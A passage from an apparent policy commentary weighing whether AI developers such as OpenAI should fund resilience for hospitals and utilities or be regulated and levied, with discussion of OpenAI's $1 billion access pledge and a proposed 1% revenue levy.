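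There is also a case that companies shouldn't try. Voters can't remove OpenAI's board as they could a government that neglects rural hospitals. A company would also be tempted to protect its customers first. And if all of a country's hospitals relied on one supplier's model, a failure of that model would affect them all. Britain's biosecurity laboratory is one way to limit these dangers, since public money pays for part of it and an independent non-profit runs it.

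This is a good answer to anyone who blames OpenAI for leaving some hospitals unprotected, but it doesn't show that resilience can replace rules for developers. If companies can't pay for enough protection, governments must, so a company that offers resilience in place of regulation is offering something mostly at other people's expense. The argument also doesn't settle how much the companies should contribute. A 1% levy on OpenAI's revenue this year would raise about $350 million in cash, more than two and a half times the Foundation's resilience grants, and public agencies could spend it on whatever the hospitals needed most. A levy on all frontier developers would also stop any of them from leaving the others to pay.

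OpenAI does better on the spending test than its critics predicted in April. Its pledge of $1 billion in access is more than publicity, even if it costs the company much less than that, and it sensibly gives priority to small utilities and local governments. But OpenAI was already asking Congress for mandatory tests and audits when it made the pledge, so the money supports resilience alongside rules. The pledge isn't evidence that OpenAI would have spent as much to make the voluntary approach of 2025 work. In 2025, when the company was asking Washington for relief from state laws, its cybersecurity grant programme was still the $1 million one from 2023.
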